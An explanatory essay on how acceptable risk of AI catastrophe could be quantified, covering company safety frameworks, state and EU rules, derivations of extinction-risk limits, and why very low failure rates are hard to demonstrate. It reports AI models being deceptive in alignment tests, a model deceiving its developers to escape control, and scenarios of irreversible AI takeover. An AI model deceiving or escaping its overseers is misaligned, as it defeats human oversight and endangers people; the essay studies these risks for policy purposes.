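A standard without a published number can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. The decision set back a company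 competing to have the best model on the market, which is good evidence that the standard was real.

In mid-November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or OpenAI may have changed the standard. Outsiders would have no direct way to check. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements have become stricter and are slowing its releases. If there were a published numerical limit, outsiders could check both models against it, provided they trusted OpenAI's measurements.

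### xAI's two numbers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model:

- The model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.
- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

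Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A model could lie often about small matters and be harmless, or be honest on nearly every question and deceive its developers only when it had a chance to escape their control. The limit was also easy to meet. Grok 4.1 passed even though, according to xAI's model card (2025), it was dishonest 49% of the time in the mode where it reasons before answering, up from 43% for Grok 4.

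The limit on restricted questions is closer to measuring a real danger, but still far from a probability of catastrophe. To calculate that probability, an assessor would have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, how many of them would get useful answers and how many of those would succeed. The limit also applies to one question at a time. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering on each attempt, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the model instead always refused 95 questions out of 100 and always answered the other five, repeating a question would make no difference, and the danger would depend on which five it answered.

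In December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the document with a framework written to comply with California's new law, and kept both numerical limits. xAI (2026) dropped them, less than a year after introducing them, in the version that took effect on June 30, 2026. The company now says it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". Two of the new version's sentences on weighing residual risk match OpenAI's framework word for word, including a promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", though only OpenAI's document lists its tiers.

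The June framework gives outsiders nothing comparable to xAI's 2025 limits, against which anyone could check a reported score. The change does not necessarily make xAI's models more dangerous. Meeting an irrelevant limit does not make a company safer, and xAI now promises a broader assessment that estimates both the probability and the severity of harm.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security.

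Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, each company must set its own criteria in advance, in its safety framework, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk to the tiers. It must justify why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.

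The Code sets no maximum probability. It requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but an estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate". Companies only have to publish a summary of their frameworks, so xAI's missing tiers may be in the version it gives to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules. The Office gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. It can challenge a company's justification, but it has no number of its own to compare with the company's criteria.

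Requiring companies to set criteria for the next tier in advance has some value, because a company that has done so will find it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that the abilities it found are fine. But a company can set lenient criteria from the start, and it may then take business from a competitor with a stricter framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident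 must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

California's law puts a number on severity but not on likelihood. Britain's guideline for industrial sites puts a number on both, limiting the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people to 1 in 5,000 per year. California's law uses the phrase "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability, and lawyers could disagree about whether a 1 in 5,000 risk is material.

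A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, California requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, but the company can usually avoid this by rewriting the rule first.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have limited risk without setting a number, and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments later removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows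 15 days for incident reports.

A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could catch a company that ignores its own framework. But Illinois sets no maximum probability of catastrophe either, so auditors have no legal limit for judging the risk itself.

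### Risk compared with what?

When companies call a risk acceptable, they often mean the marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the information on the internet or models other companies already sell. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for this approach to models that anyone can download and modify. If a library book already explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the explanation adds little danger, and withholding the model would protect almost nobody.

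However, the baseline can move. For example, the chance of a certain kind of attack might be 1 in 1,000 per year without AI, and each new model might raise it by 20% over what it was with the models already available.

| Model | Increase over earlier models | Increase over a world without AI | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 1 in 833 |
| Fifth | 20% | 149% | 1 in 402 |
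| Tenth | 20% | 519% | 1 in 162 |

A company that accepted any increase in risk below 25% would approve all ten models, and the risk would become six times as high even though each assessment of marginal risk was accurate. The same would happen if ten companies released one model each.

Marginal risk can be zero for every company while the total risk is large. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, and an attacker can use either, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the danger. The danger would disappear only if both withdrew their models. When a careless company releases a dangerous model, the marginal risk from everyone else's models falls even though the world has become less safe.

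OpenAI's policies contain both fixed and moving baselines. Its Tier 2 for biology measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline stays the same, small gains from successive models would eventually add up to a large one. Its Tier 1 for cyberattacks, by contrast, includes help equivalent to publicly available resources, which improve every year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older policy that remains in use, also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition rules out a large increase in risk, but a series of small increases could each meet it.

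The American nuclear safety goals are also marginal, but they allow a reactor to add only 0.1% to a neighbor's other risks of death. Even if a second reactor were allowed to add 0.1% to a total that included the first, the risk would hardly change. A marginal limit can therefore control total risk if each permitted increase is small enough and there are few of them. AI companies have not published how much risk each new model may add, and they release new models every few months.

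In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated both marginal and absolute risk "very low but not negligible". Marginal risk is what the company's models add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering absolute risk resembles Kosonen's proposal that people consider what everyone facing the same choice could do together, and it prevents a company from excusing its own model by pointing to an equally dangerous one. But absolute risk describes an imaginary industry in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic, so the industry's actual risk could be much higher if some are not.

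## Ways to derive a limit for AI catastrophe

AI laws set no maximum probability of catastrophe, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from something else. Possible sources include the limits for chemical plants, the rate at which species die out naturally, the value people place on wealth and longer lives, and the amount of danger that one government could remove on its own. For human extinction, the resulting limits range from less than 1 in 10^20 per year to a one-time chance of 97%.

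Little of this spread comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The strictest limits follow from choices about which existing risk to compare AI with and how much worse it is for everyone to die at once, without using any facts about AI.

### Extending the limits for industrial accidents

Britain's guideline for an industrial site allows a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills at least 50 people. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion, or 160 million times as many. On a line with a slope of −1, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

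1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10^−12 per year,

or once in 800 billion years. With a slope of −2, it falls with the square of the number of deaths:

1/5,000 × (50/8,000,000,000)² ≈ 8 × 10^−21 per year.

The Dutch line, which has the same slope but is stricter from the start, gives about 1.6 × 10^−23.

All three figures depend on treating the world's AI as a single industrial site. Britain has roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, and each gets its own allowance. At the same rate per person, the world would have about 170,000. Giving AI the combined allowance of all those sites would raise the first limit to about 2 in 10 million per year. HSE warned that its guideline may not suit even a burst dam, so the guideline is no basis for deciding whether AI should get the allowance of one site or of 170,000.

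The slope of the line needs a separate justification. The usual argument for a steep line is that a disaster also harms the wider community, but this doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors to be harmed. A better reason to treat extinction as especially bad is that it prevents all future generations from existing. That reason doesn't apply to an accident that kills 1,000 people, so it supports a sudden drop at the very end of the line rather than a steeper slope throughout.

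HSE's limits on individual risk lead to a very different limit for AI. If AI has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk of dying from it is 1 in a million per year, which HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would allow almost a 1% chance of extinction over a century, provided the risk was also reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

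Two guidelines from the same regulator therefore differ by a factor of 800,000 when applied to the same event. They agree for an accident that kills 10,000 people, since 0.01/10,000 is 1 in a million. They diverge for larger disasters because a limit on individual risk takes no account of how many other people die. Using the individual limit for extinction assumes that 8 billion deaths together are no worse than 8 billion separate ones, and that the loss of future generations doesn't count.

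### Comparing AI with natural extinction

Another method starts from the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall derived their upper bound on it from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving that long is

(1 − μ)^200,000.

If μ is 1 in 14,000, this chance is about one in a million, so a risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with the record. If μ is 1 in 87,000, the chance is 10%, so the natural risk is probably lower than that too.

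The American nuclear safety goals let a reactor add up to 0.1% to its neighbors' other risks. Applying the same fraction to a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 per year would limit the risk from AI to about 1 in 87 million per year. But 1 in 87,000 is an upper bound, and the true figure could be far smaller. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If humans face a similar natural risk, about 1 in a million per year, the limit for AI falls to about 1 in a billion.

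Basing the limit on the natural extinction rate assumes that a risk people never chose shows how much more they should accept. People lived with the risk from asteroids because they had no alternative. Now that they can detect asteroids and perhaps deflect them, governments pay for programs to do so. The comparison is still useful as a check, since a limit far above the natural rate would allow AI to become the main threat to human survival.

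Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has proposed limits between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control is below the limit. According to The New World's *Germansplaining*, he told a conference in Munich that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from AI. He said some chief executives put the risk near 1 in 10, which is 10 million times higher.

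Russell's nuclear comparison varies between interviews. The Munich version is 100 times stricter than the NRC's target for core damage, though it matches the agency's goal for large releases from new designs. His limit for AI also doesn't follow from the nuclear figure, because a 1 in a million chance of a meltdown that killed 1,000 people means the same number of expected deaths as a 1 in 8 trillion chance of extinction. The comparison with asteroids supports his number much better.

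His factor of 10 million is also too large if the chief executives were talking about more than one year. A 1 in 10 chance spread over 20 years is about 1 in 190 per year, which is about 530,000 times the limit of 1 in 100 million. The conclusion that the industry is nowhere near the limit would still hold.

Participants in a workshop described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned against applying limits from aviation and nuclear power. Frontier AI changes constantly, has a short record of incidents, and is general-purpose, so an assessor has to consider many uses, while a reactor has one. The participants added that every threshold contains value judgments, which a precise probability can hide. This is a strong objection to presenting 1.25 × 10^−12 as a technical result, but it applies just as much to a limit stated in words, because a company that calls a risk "acceptable"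 makes the same kind of judgment and discloses less of it.

### Weighing extinction against growth

None of these limits accounts for what people would gain from advanced AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a one-time extinction risk a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, or utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is greater than 1, utility approaches a maximum as consumption grows.

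For γ = 2, the utility of a year of life with consumption c is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where today's average American consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of 0. Today's utility is therefore 6. Jones chose this value because Americans appear to value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's model, utility would rise only from 6 to 7 if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight. If the alternative were permanent stagnation, people should accept up to a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of extinction for that gain. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the gain anyway, after discounting the future, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 14 (7.1%).

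Jones made the same calculation for AI that raises growth to 10% a year, and for AI that also halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Better health raises the limit so much because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200.

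The results also depend on how the risk builds up. In a simpler version of the model, growth is 10% a year and the risk accumulates for as long as people use the AI. With γ = 1 and a risk of 1% a year, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a 33% chance of extinction over that period. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to show the trade-off.

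Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no better health, counting future years more heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good life would accept a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling.

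Jones's model and the individual-risk method both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, which would lower the limits. His model also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. If a society can reduce a 4% risk to 0.1% by waiting five years, it isn't justified in accepting the 4% risk just because that is better than never having AI.

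In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) addresses part of this gap. He assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk is justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

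This approach doesn't give a fixed limit, because the right level of risk depends on the price of reducing it further, much as it does under ALARP. By the same reasoning, removing a 1 in a million chance of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or $3.4 billion in total. A safeguard that did this would be worth buying for $1 billion, however small the risk already was, but not for $10 billion.

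### Weighing extinction against longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now. He argues that superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, which is Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough.

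He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well could cure aging and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

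These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence at once and never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer, and his results for that case imply much lower limits. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die in a year, or 0.2% in a month. Those people would lose their chance of a very long life if the launch waited another month, so waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The table gives the delays he calculates to be best for an initial risk of 50%, and the risk remaining at launch.

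| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

The risk at launch doesn't depend on the initial risk, as long as the initial risk is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the initial risk is 20% instead of 50% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years and the remaining risk is again about 3.4%. The important fact is how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that for extinction.

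The tolerance for very high risks also depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. If the risk is 50% and will never fall, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch, because centuries of extra life are worth much less than the decades people would put at risk.

Bostrom says his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, omits important considerations and doesn't settle what would be best overall. The largest omission is everyone who would be born later. If only people alive today count, it makes no difference whether humanity continues after them. One reader objects in a comment that even existing people want more than years of life, because they also want their children to be happy and the world to go on. The reader also notes that a real patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas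 in Bostrom's version a planner decides for everyone.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean toward total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AIs could be far happier and more numerous than humans, a total utilitarian might accept a serious risk of human extinction, or even welcome it, to create them. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

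Hendrycks's criticism of total utilitarianism doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation, which gives no weight to AIs or to anyone not yet born. It applies somewhat better to Jones's model, which adds up wellbeing across people but counts only human wellbeing. Hendrycks's other claim, that a small group "should not be allowed to gamble the future of human civilization", is harder for Bostrom or Jones to answer. Someone could accept every number in Bostrom's tables and still deny that a company may act on them without asking the people it would put at risk.

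### The ceiling of 1% per month

The AI Futures Project derives its example of a 1% monthly limit from how much the United States could reduce the risk alone. It imagines that independent assessors study the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With strict regulation, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The group then divides the 40% among three companies.

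Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk h, then

(1 − h)^54 = 0.6,

and h is 0.94%, which the group rounds to 1%. The calculation is correct as far as it goes, but 18 months is how long the transition would take at full speed, and strict regulation would slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Suppose they used that year, so that the transition took 30 months. Companies that used their full 1% every month would then run a total risk of about 60%, not 40%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of 0.57% per month.

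The group expects the danger to grow during the transition, so the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the average. It would also tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour covers a single failure condition, but a company is more like a whole airplane. Regulators started from a total of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all of an airplane's systems. An allowance of 1% per month is about 140 times that total and 14,000 times the single-failure limit.

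Because the ceiling depends on what regulation can achieve, it becomes more lenient as AI becomes more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the benefit of moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early in the transition. The shift reduces a 75% risk at full speed to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, the remaining risks would give ceilings of 1.3% and 0.28% per company per month. Gan describes the inputs as judgments about risk, not estimates of real probabilities.

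OSHA's benzene limit also rested on what industry could feasibly achieve. HSE combines feasibility with an upper limit, but the argument for the 1% ceiling includes no such limit. The AI Futures Project can defend the ceiling as better than a 75% risk, but would prefer an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades more time. If such an agreement is possible, 40% is no longer the lowest achievable risk, and the argument for 1% no longer holds.

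These methods give the following limits for extinction, or for a takeover that could lead to it.

| Method | Limit | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| British line for industrial accidents, slope −1 | 1.25 × 10^−12 per year | All AI counts as one industrial site |
| The same, slope −2 | 8 × 10^−21 per year | Each death counts for more when more people die together |
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 10,000 at most | Extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths |
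| 0.1% of natural extinction risk | About 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | Natural risk shows how much more to accept |
| Jones, 10% growth | 1.9% to 35%, once | How fast wealth loses its value |
| Bostrom, now or never | 33% to 97%, once | Only people alive today count |
| Bostrom, with waiting | 0.5% to 19%, once | Safety research keeps reducing the risk |
| AI Futures Project | 1% per company per month | The United States acts without China |

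### Who may set the number

Every company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it publishes that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a developer that called the science of AI risk assessment too immature for precise criteria. The paper recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

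Publishing the limit would show people the risk they are exposed to, but it would not give the company the right to choose that limit. The company receives most of the profit from a release, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. They note that the NRC consulted the public about its nuclear safety goals, and that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

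Individual consent can't determine the limit for AI catastrophe. A patient who dislikes the odds can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, partly because the public can't opt out. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto over AI. Getting everyone to agree to a ban would be just as hard, since some people are dying of diseases that AI might cure.

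People would also choose different limits even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's reasoning, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left up to 25%. In Jones's model, poor people should generally accept more risk than rich people, because extra income improves their lives more. A limit set at the average of these preferences would expose young and rich people to more risk than they want.

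Elected governments routinely settle such disagreements, but each one answers only to its own voters. If the US Congress adopted the 1% ceiling, the roughly 96% of the world's people who live outside the United States would face the same danger without having had a vote. An international agreement would represent more people, but still not future generations, who would lose the most from extinction and might gain the most from safe AI.

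Surveys can help set a limit if they ask people how much risk they would accept. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but this is the risk they expected, not the risk they would accept. A useful survey of the public would have to specify the event, the period, the benefits and what would happen if nobody built the AI. The benefits matter because people who would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for a cure for cancer might refuse it for a better office assistant.

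The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked experts how risk thresholds should be justified. The organizers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI specialists, and 166 took part. They rated several possible grounds for a threshold, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries and people's preferences. They generally agreed that a threshold should be justified, enforceable and open to outside verification, but reached no consensus on how to justify one. They also expected conflicts of interest and warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

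Whoever sets the limit must also decide how competing developers share it. A separate limit for each company would let the total risk grow as more companies join. If each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, ten companies would together run a risk of about 70% a year, compared with 30% for three. A cap on the total prevents this, but someone must then divide it. Equal shares would shrink every time a new company entered. An auction would let the richest companies buy the right to put everyone at risk. A regulator could instead favor the developers whose models bring the greatest benefit for the least risk, but it would have to judge both the benefits and the risks. It would also have to reserve part of the cap for dangers that belong to no single company, such as stolen models or AI systems from several companies acting together.

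### What a justification must contain

If a government announced that the risk of an AI catastrophe must stay below 1 in 100 million per year, it would first have to say which catastrophe it means and whether the limit covers one model, one company or the whole world. It would then have to justify the number. It could argue that this level of risk adds about 0.1% to the highest plausible natural risk, which is a reason people can examine and reject. If it argued instead that the limit matches nuclear safety standards, it would also have to explain why a standard for a reactor suits an event that could kill everyone.

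Koessler and colleagues identify three further choices: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The treatment of uncertainty can change the result more than the choice of method. If an assessor is 90% sure that the risk is 1 in a billion but gives a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the most likely value meets the government's limit, but the average is 10,000 times above it. If the limit doesn't specify which value to use, whoever writes the assessment decides.

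The justification must also compare the limit with realistic alternatives. Jones and Bostrom show that a risk of several percent can be better than never building AI, and the AI Futures Project argues that a 40% risk is better than a 75% risk. Neither comparison shows that the risk is acceptable if waiting, narrower AI or an international agreement would achieve most of the benefit with less danger. If the government thinks those options are unavailable, it should say why and commit to lowering the limit if one becomes available.

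Companies then need a version of the limit that they can apply to a model. Suppose the government allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that one company's model leads to an engineered pandemic, and expects 100 groups a year to try to create one. Each group can then have at most a one in a million chance of success. The company has to work out which model abilities would give a group a better chance than that, and set its capability threshold below them. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds in this indirect way.

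*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also takes a practical approach, advising policymakers and companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. It treats eight kinds of risk separately, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. Separate thresholds are easier to apply than a single number for catastrophe, but the government also needs a limit on the total risk.

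Finally, the government has to decide in advance what happens when a company exceeds the limit. Most experts in the survey agreed that the company should tell the public and the main stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. For a limit on extinction risk, a public announcement after the fact could come too late, so the rule would have to require a company to stop while the risk was still only an estimate.

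## Whether a very small AI risk can be demonstrated

A company that had to keep its risk of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 100 million per year would also have to convince somebody that it had done so. The most direct evidence would be a long record without failures. Suppose every trial of a system has the same chance p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of N trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time satisfies

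(1 − p)^N = 0.05,

and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tester who has seen 3,000 trials and no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 1 failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. AI developers can shorten this by running many copies at once. A million copies would finish in about four months. But if the developer then puts a million copies into service, that rate means a failure every six weeks on average, so the developer needs a lower rate.

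How small a risk a developer can demonstrate depends on the amount of testing compared with the amount of use. To show with 95% confidence that a year of use carries less than a 1% chance of failure, a developer needs testing equivalent to 300 years of the same use, with no failures. For a limit of 1 in 100 million, it needs the equivalent of 300 million years.

### Lessons from critical software

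Engineers ran into this problem when airplanes began to depend on software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

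t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 1% chance of lasting another 99,000. No practical amount of testing would convince the observer that the program fails only once in a billion hours unless they were almost convinced beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including the record of similar programs, the quality of the development process and formal proofs. They concluded that this evidence helps, but not nearly enough, so even if a program is that reliable, nobody could know it before using it.

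Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even running 10,000 copies at once, testers would wait more than a century on average to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, modest testing of each one supports a very low failure rate for the group. But testers would also have to show that the failures are independent, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, the versions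 failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Regulators don't rely on test flights alone when they approve airplanes. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a test such as firing birds into it is one step among many. They criticize AI safety arguments that amount to saying the developer looked for problems before release and found none. They want evidence from the whole life of the system, starting with the choice of training methods. That would strengthen the argument, but AI developers train a model's behavior instead of designing it, and they can rarely point to the part that prevents a catastrophe, whereas engineers can usually say which part of an engine prevents a given failure.

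### A certificate for a failure rate

Regulators could still ask for a statistical test. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority choose a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions in which it must hold. The developer then has to show that the system's failure probability stays below that maximum. Their example is an emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians, with a maximum failure probability of 1 in a billion per hour, taken from aviation.

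The tester starts with a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many copies with slight alterations, such as glare or the marks of a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records the highest score the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a change of scale, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. The tester repeats this for many photographs and averages the results.

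The average comes from a sample, so the tester uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far it could be from the true value. With N photographs, the chance that the average is too low by more than t is at most

e^(−2Nt²).

Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the required N in advance. For t of 1 in a billion and 99% confidence, N is about 2.3 × 10^18. A computer that processed a million photographs a second would take 73,000 years to get through that many. N is this large because the formula doesn't account for how rare the failures are. The rule of three would require only about 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

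The assumption that results follow a bell curve is weaker. A 1-in-a-billion result lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples will rarely include one more than three and a half away. The tester can check that the curve fits near the mean but has to assume that it also fits at six standard deviations.

Levy and Perl cite tests in which the method came within 1% of the exact answer for small networks of about 300 neurons. For language models reading text with typos, it came within 0.17 percentage points. That error is small compared with a failure rate of about 6%, but it is 1.7 million times the aviation limit. Language models' scores also often don't follow a bell curve, and in those cases the method cannot support a formal certificate.

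The certificate covers random disturbances of familiar inputs. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, inputs unlike those in the sample, and changes in the system's environment after certification. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. A brake manufacturer can cover some of these gaps with other safeguards, but most accounts of an AI catastrophe fall within them, since they involve an attacker, a new situation or a rare trigger.

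### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as their next output when given random text of a certain kind. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates and picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, and in that many runs ordinary sampling would produce the chosen token less than once on average.

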